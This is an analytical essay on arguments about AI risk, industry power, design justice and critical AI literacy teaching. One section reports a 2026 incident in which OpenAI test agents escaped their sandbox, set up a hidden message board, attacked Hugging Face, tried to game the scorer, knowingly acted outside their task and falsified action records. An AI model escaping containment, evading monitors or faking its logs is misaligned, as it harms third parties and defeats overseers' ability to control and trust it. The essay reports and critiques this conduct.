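Early in her career, Timnit Gebru, who wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Bender, asked Elon Musk why he prioritized hypothetical future threats over environmental and other harms that were already happening. The journalist Karen Hao tells the story in *Empire of AI*, and Open Humanities quotes Gebru's remark that nobody has to "project into the future" to see AI's ill effects. A milder version of the distraction argument appeared on Schneier on Security (2023), the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier. The essay concedes that people shouldn't dismiss the nightmare scenarios out of hand, but argues that those scenarios shouldn't "strategically distract from more immediate concerns".

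In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this causal claim. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw news headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked how worried participants were about various dangers.

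Contrary to the distraction theory, reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In every condition, people were much more concerned about these harms than about catastrophe. Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted a result that helped those who warn of catastrophe. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* complains that she announced the finding by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom".

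Research by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) on how to interest the public in governing AI is compatible with this. They argue that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have trouble imagining exponential growth. Concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If warnings about extinction are meant to capture public attention, they aren't working very well.

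But a survey measures what people feel shortly after reading some headlines. It doesn't show whether months of front-page coverage would have a different effect, and it doesn't directly measure how foundations, newspapers or parliaments respond. People can worry about two things at once, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for the other, and a legislative committee has only so many days in a session.

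The critics' evidence looks strongest on funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that OpenAI has offered grants for work on controlling "superhuman" systems since 2023. These are large sums for a young field. But to show that the money was diverted, critics would need to know where it would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy also funds work on malaria and the treatment of farm animals, so the money would not obviously have gone to research on biased hiring software.

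At least one case in lawmaking goes against the theory. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission and the most prominent politician to adopt the Center for AI Safety's warning, repeated its sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament. Three months later, the European Union's negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which restricts the use of AI in hiring, credit and policing, and the EU went on to regulate present harms more heavily than anywhere else. One law can't settle what happens in Washington, where Congress might well hold a hearing on extinction and pass no legislation.

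The distraction argument also has a problem that no survey could fix. Anyone who calls extinction a distraction is already assuming that it's unlikely, just as someone who complains that a smoke alarm interrupts the washing-up is assuming there's no fire. That assumption might be true, but the critic has to argue for it.

### Who gets to write the rules

A company that says it has built something terribly dangerous also implies that it understands the danger better than anyone else. Hao writes that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic worked to keep "frontier" models, the most capable and potentially dangerous ones, at the center of discussions about regulation. This helped move attention away from the products they were already selling. Bareis and Ackerl argue that catastrophe narratives already influence power relations and produce political lock-in, and they include von der Leyen's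 speech as an example. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications, and that shaping the discourse about AI "is itself a form of power".

Dismissing the warnings here seems to me a mistake, and the argument holds even if they are true. A real epidemic can enrich a dishonest drug company. If the government believes Anthropic about the danger, that doesn't mean it should let Anthropic write the safety tests.

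The strength of the argument depends heavily on which policy is being proposed. A licensing system with expensive compliance rules would probably suit the largest companies, because they can afford the lawyers. But the pause that the Future of Life Institute wanted would have stopped the leading labs in particular, and the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid the product those labs say they're trying to make. It's hard to see how banning a company's main goal would give it authority.

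Warnings can also be used against whoever issues them. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, drew on OpenAI's own disclosures when he sued the company in November 2026. OpenAI had reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and it later published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. After these public statements, OpenAI will struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the problems.

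### The idea of intelligence

Gebru and Torres make the most philosophical of these objections. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to ideologies with roots in eugenics. They also argue that a machine supposed to do everything has no definite specification, so engineers can't test whether it's safe. On this view, the fear of "superintelligence" inherits the flawed idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with some people above others and a machine about to surpass everyone.

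Goodlad, too, connects the ranking of intelligence with eugenics and objects to likening machines to human minds. But she does not argue in her 2026 interview or her essay with Samuel Baker that eugenics discredits the warnings about extinction.

The history is worth knowing, but it doesn't by itself refute the argument that AI is dangerous. An idea can have disreputable origins and still be correct, as Galton's work on regression shows. More importantly, the argument depends on systems being good at particular tasks, such as writing software, finding security flaws and persuading people, and sometimes doing what their makers didn't want. It doesn't require a single ladder of intelligence. Such a system could be hopeless at raising a child, and it wouldn't have to be conscious or understand language as people do.

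Gebru and Torres's point about testing is stronger. Nobody can check that a general-purpose system will stay within bounds unless someone can say what the system is for. But this is a reason to be more afraid, so it fits poorly with the rest of the argument.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. These agents are language models connected to tools that let them carry out long tasks by themselves. As KQED reported, "The models were told to hack", but nobody told them to break into another company's servers. They escaped the supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

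OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. Some of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents used this makeshift message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

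OpenAI and others initially said that the hundreds of agents that attacked a company were after the answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce passing answers, but they expected the scorer to disqualify any agent that had obtained them improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

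Two other findings are relevant to the argument about control. Agents wrote in their reasoning before acting that the attack was outside their assigned task, and they joined it anyway. They also researched how to falsify records of their actions. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small-scale.

The break-in itself isn't in dispute, but the details call for some caution. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because there were so many long transcripts to read, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", so I'd treat the percentages as rough.

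California's suit mostly attributes the attack to negligence by OpenAI rather than to systems acting against instructions. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, and CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that missing safeguards led to it. He wants the court to find that OpenAI is a public nuisance, make it change its practices and take away any profits from the risky ones. The leaky test environment, the broken tasks and the fact that the victim noticed first all support him. *AI #185* adds that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose an earlier incident.

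Yet the complaint also describes models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the people monitoring them. Bonta needs that description, since the attack was foreseeable only because people already knew such systems sometimes behave this way. If a man keeps a dog that bites and leaves the gate open, a court can blame him without deciding that the dog is harmless, and the more dangerous the dog, the worse his conduct looks. The two accounts of Hugging Face support each other in the same way.

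This incident is hard to classify as only a present harm or only a future risk. Hugging Face was harmed by an existing product, which is the kind of case critics of hype ask people to look at. The incident was also a small example of what the 2023 signatories feared, in which capable systems coordinate against their operators' wishes and hide the evidence. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, not to gain their freedom like the AI in *Ex Machina*.

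The Hugging Face incident was a long way from extinction, since a company with an ordinary security team stopped the agents. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued, as Schneier on Security reports, that existential dangers won't arrive suddenly and that we'll have time to change course. The incident gives his argument some support, because it was a visible and survivable warning. But time helps only if somebody notices the warning and tells everyone else, and OpenAI's record on both was poor.

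OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single out one company for a challenge that every major lab has identified. He has a point about the facts, since The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major companies. But this is a weak defense of OpenAI, because a careful company prepares for a known problem. And if Pusateri is right, a judge who fixed everything wrong at OpenAI would still leave the same problem at its competitors.

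## The alternative: design justice and critical AI literacies

A court can order an AI company to change its practices, but usually only after the company has built something and someone has been hurt. Goodlad wants other people to have a say much earlier. She supports design justice, and she wants students to investigate chatbots before they decide whether to use them.

### Two weeks in Pretoria

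In a design justice project, the people who will have to live with a system take part before anyone has decided what to build, or whether to build it. Companies usually build a product first and then ask customers how they like it. The maker of a mental health chatbot, for example, might ask users whether its replies feel warm enough, but a group of patients involved from the start could ask for cheaper human counselors.

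John Noel Viaña, a researcher at the Australian National University (ANU), spoke at the Global Humanities Institute on Design Justice AI, which met at the University of Pretoria from June 30 to July 13, 2024. *Innovative approaches to AI ethics at the Global Humanities Institute*, a report from RegNet, ANU's school of regulation, describes his talk on whether chatbots can and should have a role in mental health care, especially for people from racial and ethnic minorities.

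Goodlad led the project with a $250,000 grant from the Mellon Foundation, according to UConn Today's *Design Justice AI Initiative Encourages International Collaboration on Emerging Questions*. The organizers came from Rutgers, Pretoria, ANU, the University of Connecticut and Wayne State University. Bode's (2023) call for participants, *CFP*, offered funded places to advanced graduate students and to researchers within twelve years of their doctorates. According to RegNet's project page, the organizers aimed to envision machine learning systems that are safe, accountable and receptive to many voices, as well as to criticize existing ones.

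One event was a "Discotech", short for "discovering technology", where participants and local people tried out tools together and discussed them. This format suits the theory because residents can explain what is wrong with a tool without knowing how to program.

Kate Henne, one of the organizers, praised the depth of the discussions. Viaña concluded that generative AI could encourage the use of local and Indigenous languages but also damage the environment and exploit workers in the global south. Both ran the event or spoke at it, so the work that followed is better evidence than their impressions. The organizers planned to support laboratories that would work with communities, and to produce blogs, research templates, experimental datasets, lectures and articles. Critical AI @ Rutgers' *Critical AI Symposium* (2025) announced a follow-up day in May 2025 with four panels of continuing work.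 Scholars make most of these things for one another and for their students. A design justice project fully succeeds only when what the affected people said changes a system, and the organizers' list of planned products includes no such change.

The most durable result is probably Design Justice Labs, a web platform that, according to Critical AI @ Rutgers, publishes peer-reviewed, open-access resources for teachers and students. UCHRI says it also publishes student-led research projects, so an undergraduate's study of a chatbot can reach readers outside the course.

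Funding is a problem for all of this work. When DOGE canceled Goodlad's NEH grant in April 2025, it showed how easily a change of government can cut off this kind of work. The grants are also tiny compared with what the industry spends. Critical AI @ Rutgers, citing the journalist Karen Hao, reports that in 2024 Microsoft was spending about $10 billion a quarter on expanding its data centers. At that rate, the company spent an amount equal to the whole Pretoria grant about every three minutes.

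### Studying a chatbot

The Rutgers group calls its teaching guide a "living document", since many people have revised it after Goodlad and Sharon Stoerger wrote the first draft. They chose the word "literacies" because they want students and teachers to make decisions about technology instead of passively consuming it. They list five:

- telling the AI of science fiction from technologies that exist
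- understanding how language models work, where their data comes from, what human labor they need and what harm they do
- separating hype from useful information
- knowing how chatbots differ from search engines, and the problems with using chatbots for research
- understanding the ELIZA effect, especially when companies sell chatbots as companions, tutors or therapists

The group admits that chatbots and search engines are getting harder to tell apart because Google now puts AI-generated summaries next to its links.

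One of the exercises is about automated summaries. Suppose a class has read Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), whose narrator recommends that poor Irish families sell their babies as food. The lesson would go roughly like this:

1. The teacher generates a summary of the pamphlet in advance but doesn't show it to anyone.
2. Each student picks a passage that she found challenging, provocative or illuminating. One student might choose the narrator's list of ideas that he refuses to hear about, such as taxing absentee landlords. Swift wanted reforms like these, so the serious argument is in the part that the narrator waves away.
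3. After a discussion, the teacher shows the class the summary. The students look for what it identified, skipped, took out of context or misread. It might correctly explain that the pamphlet is satire and leave out the list of reforms.
4. The students compare the summary with Wikipedia's article, where they can see the sources and the history of edits. If the wording is similar, they discuss who deserves credit, and how they would feel if their own writing turned up in a chatbot's answer without their names.

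The order matters because a student who reads the summary first will tend to find in Swift whatever the summary emphasizes. If she picks her passage first, she can check the summary against it. Unlike a customer, who wants to know whether the summary saves time, she is finding out what she would lose by relying on it, and she can do that only by reading the pamphlet.

The exercise is unfinished as research, though. The Rutgers group tells teachers that models often build summaries from the parts of a reading that resemble their training data, which a researcher would treat as a hypothesis to test. One summary is also too few, because a model that leaves out Swift's list half the time has an even chance of looking careful. If the class generated ten summaries and all of them left out the list, the students could fairly conclude that the model usually omits it, since a model with a 50% omission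 rate would leave it out of all ten only once in 1,024 tries.

They would also need some summaries written by people, because people skip things too. Peters and Chin-Yee made this comparison for scientific texts in a 2025 study that the group cites. Summaries from leading models were too sweeping in 26% to 73% of cases, and the models overgeneralized nearly five times as often as human summarizers. Those models are now out of date, but a class could run a small version of the test on new ones.

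### What happens to learning

Goodlad has recently made strong claims about education. The Franklin Humanities Institute's notice for her September talk at Duke University, *Lauren Goodlad, "Teaching Critical AI Literacies"* (2026), describes generative AI as "posing serious harm to student learning and critical skills".

The best overview of the evidence comes from Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, which collects research on AI in schools. Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 1,686 papers in its collection at the end of June 2026, up from 818 previously. But *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) found that only 52 of them, about 3%, could test cause and effect. The rest can easily mislead. For example, if students who use chatbots get lower grades, this may be because struggling students are more likely to ask for help.

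*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week article, reports that some uses of AI looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats. According to Walker and colleagues, the hub's previous review, in March, found mixed results when students used AI and more promise when educators did. The Stanford group warns against generalizing across American schools, since only five of the new studies of students took place there. The group also focuses on schoolchildren, while Goodlad writes mostly about college.

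A chatbot's design may explain some of the mixed results. In a study that the Rutgers group cites as evidence of "substantial learning loss", Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high school students a chatbot for math practice, and the students did worse once they had to work without it. But the researchers also tried a version that gave hints instead of answers, and it largely avoided the damage. So "serious harm" seems fair when a chatbot does a student's homework, but it's too strong for generative AI in general.

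Enthusiasts have exaggerated more. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 studies that pool earlier research on AI in education. All 39 were favorable, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, calls such papers "fatally flawed". Pooling many bad studies makes a wrong result look more certain. Goodlad is right that schools have been buying AI products without good evidence that they work.

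*What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), by Zhi, Long and colleagues, reports an experiment on poetry, which is closer to her own field. The researchers paid 400 American adults to interpret Linda Pastan's "Love Poem", Marilyn Nelson's "Dusting" and Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B". Participants first read each poem alone. They then had to identify a distinctive word or phrase, a line that reveals the poet's perspective and an element of style, and explain what each did for the poem. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups: 141 worked without help, 115 saw one interpretation by the language model GPT-4o, and 144 had three available.

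Graders scored the quality of people's own interpretations of the poems from 1 to 5. People who saw one AI interpretation scored 0.87 points higher than people without help, and those who had three available scored 0.59 points higher. Seeing one interpretation also made the poems more enjoyable, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by 2.64. If half of the unaided readers rated a poem 5 or more out of 7, about 73% of the readers with one AI interpretation would. Three interpretations didn't increase enjoyment.

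People who had never taken a college humanities course enjoyed the poems more with AI. Experienced readers did not, and having three interpretations made them less confident. The beginners' enjoyment is evidence against the view that AI always spoils reading.

GPT-4o had done exactly the same exercise, and its answers were on the screen while participants wrote theirs, so some of the gain in scores may come from borrowing. People who said they had used the AI, or whose wording overlapped with it, scored closer to its level but enjoyed themselves less. This comparison wasn't randomized, and people who disliked a poem may have relied on the AI more. Roughly half of participants said they hadn't used it, and one called it "a threat that I had to do better than". Zhi and colleagues didn't ask anyone to interpret a fourth poem without help, so the experiment shows how people perform with AI, not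 what they learn from it.

None of these results show that Goodlad's own method works. A course in critical AI literacies is a way of teaching, like an AI tutor, so researchers could randomly assign classes to it and test whether the students become better readers or better judges of sales claims.

### One bad answer

Some of Goodlad's allies think their field needs better methods before it teaches them to students. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) include themselves in this criticism in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*. They describe a practice they call "humanities red teaming", after the security experts who attack a system to find its weak points. A scholar asks a chatbot questions until it gives a silly answer, then treats the answer as a refutation of generative AI. Critics also built arguments on image generators' tendency to draw hands with too many fingers, a flaw that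 developers later fixed.

The three bad habits that Offert and Dhaliwal identify all contribute to this practice. They call each one a "casuistry", meaning roughly that a scholar stretches a general theory to cover a case it doesn't fit.

They connect "benchmark casuistry", or judging a whole system by one output, with a careless reading of Alan Turing. In 1950, Turing predicted that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. Checking that prediction takes many conversations with many questioners, but critics often stop after one conversation.

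The "black box casuistry" is the assumption that nobody can see inside a model, and that the only way to study it is therefore to type in questions and read the answers. But historians can trace how developers build new models from older designs, and sometimes from entire older models. Companies also benefit from the mystery because it makes their products seem more powerful.

"Stack casuistry" treats software as a fixed pile of layers, so that a glitch at the top exposes the structure underneath. This approach worked better when a program gave everyone the same answer. A chatbot's answers vary by chance, and companies constantly test different versions on different users, so the next person may be talking to a different system. Offert and Dhaliwal suggest thinking instead of "pipelines" through which data and models keep moving.

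They aren't defending the industry. They think AI's failures "go much deeper than a handful of examples might suggest". They say critics should learn from technical researchers while applying their own skill at close reading to the systems themselves.

The Rutgers guide contains both good and bad practice by this standard. It mentions that Google's AI search feature once called Barack Obama a Muslim president, which is a single embarrassing answer. It also cites a 2024 test by Proof News, a data journalism group, in which five leading models gave wrong or misleading information about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump 30% of the time. A student can repeat that test on this year's models to see whether they have improved.

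### Whether literacy is enough

Matthew Kirschenbaum and Rita Raley, both professors of English, doubt that better teaching can deal with the problem. In *AI and the University as a Service* (2024), they say that new literacies and collaboration with computer scientists are necessary, and that they have argued for both themselves, but they don't find these arguments "adequate to the present moment".

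They worry most about how universities make decisions. A "University as a Service" provides lecturers, content and degrees, and rents nearly everything else from outside companies. In one of their scenarios, a company offers to run the cameras in a university's lecture halls so that the university can meet its legal duties to disabled students. The company keeps the recordings, trains language models on them and later sells the university access to those models. Technology officers choose the products, and academic staff manage the results. A student there could master all five literacies and still have no influence over the contract.

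Kirschenbaum and Raley are also impatient with criticism that ends by declaring AI overblown and unprofitable. It may be both, they write, but a few companies already have a firm hold on the research and resources. This objection applies to parts of the Rutgers guide, which discusses OpenAI's losses at length. Among other things, Kirschenbaum and Raley would like the humanities to help build public collections of training data.

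Goodlad has moved some way toward them. In her Duke talk, given in collaboration with a project of the American Association of University Professors in North Carolina, she called for institutions to share decisions "from the ground up". A professors' association can at least ask to see a contract before the university signs it. But Kirschenbaum and Raley expect faculty committees to have trouble stopping such deals, and Goodlad hasn't explained how her approach would do better.

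Lauren Klein and seven co-authors try to persuade the people who build and study the models. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, which they revised in January 2026, offers eight claims, each with some advice:

| Claim | Advice to AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Models make words, but people make meaning | Learn theories of meaning from outside linguistics |
| AI requires an understanding of culture | Say whether "culture" means a group of people or the things they make |
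| AI can never be "representative" | Stop chasing a representative dataset and admit that every dataset has a perspective |
| Bigger models are not always better | Ask first whether a small model would do, and involve experts in the subject |
| Not all training data is equivalent | Consider what the texts are, and not only how they affect performance |
| Openness is not an easy fix | Ask whose knowledge you are using and whether you have permission |
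| Limited access to computing power lets companies capture research | Work out your own part in that economy |
| Treating people as universal makes for narrow human subjects | Learn the history of abstraction and extraction |

The advice about small models and about defining "culture" is specific enough for a researcher to follow. The last two rows are closer to appeals to conscience, and a researcher who agreed with them might still not know what to do differently.

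Klein and her co-authors call their claims "bridges and not walls", which is close to what Goodlad hoped for when she started *Critical AI*. They list her journal among the humanities' recent achievements, but they also say that people outside the humanities rarely read or cite such work, which is a problem for a journal meant to influence technologists.

### Refusal and permission

Emily Bender thinks humanities scholars should resist calls to use AI in their teaching and research. In her February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she argued that with each refusal "we make it easier for others (and ourselves) to refuse again". This is an argument about habits and norms. An instructor who forbids chatbots seems odd if everyone else in the department allows them, but not if half of them forbid chatbots too. Bender also wants people who reject AI to talk about what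 they value, such as authenticity, accountability and credit for artists.

She doesn't want critics to make exceptions for AI that might work in somebody else's field. Her example is protein-folding models, which biologists have found useful. She thinks these models make chatbots harder to criticize because both are called "AI", so she wants people who call their work AI to have to show that it isn't "slop". It's reasonable to ask sellers for evidence. But a useful protein model is no reason not to criticize a bad chatbot, and critics can avoid the confusion by naming the system they mean, as Goodlad's journal asks them to.

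Bender quotes the art historians Drimmer and Nygren, who wrote in 2025 that AI's only benefit to research in their field had been to show how poorly equipped it is. That may have been their experience, but a scholar who refuses to use the systems will have trouble noticing if it stops being true, and would have to rely on other people to keep testing them.

Goodlad and Bender are colleagues, and Bender advised on an early draft of the Rutgers guide. Yet the guide doesn't ask for a ban. The group suggests that teachers decide according to what each course is for:

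- A computer science instructor might forbid chatbots in an introductory course and allow them for coding in an advanced one.
- Graduate students might use them to correct grammar, if they document that the research is their own.
- A humanities instructor might forbid them for essays but have students compare a chatbot's sources with a library database's.
- Law or design students might test them for copyright infringement.

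Students may also ask for an assignment that doesn't require signing up for a chatbot. The group advises against relying on software that claims to detect AI writing, because it leads to false accusations, and recommends that a suspicious teacher ask the student how she wrote the paper. Outside the classroom, the group, like Goodlad, welcomes specialized systems for weather prediction and drug research.

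So Goodlad is close to Bender on student essays and more permissive about most other things. The evidence on learning gives her approach some support, because a chatbot's effects seem to depend on how a student uses it. But the Rutgers group writes that no teacher or student can "neutralize AI's pervasive harms", which is hard to reconcile with the list of permitted uses. A student in the advanced programming course still depends on underpaid raters and on text that companies took without permission, however well she understands her code. Bender's refusal is more consistent on this point. To justify the permitted uses, Goodlad needs to argue that they do enough good to outweigh these harms, perhaps because people who have studied a system closely can demand better treatment for the workers behind it.
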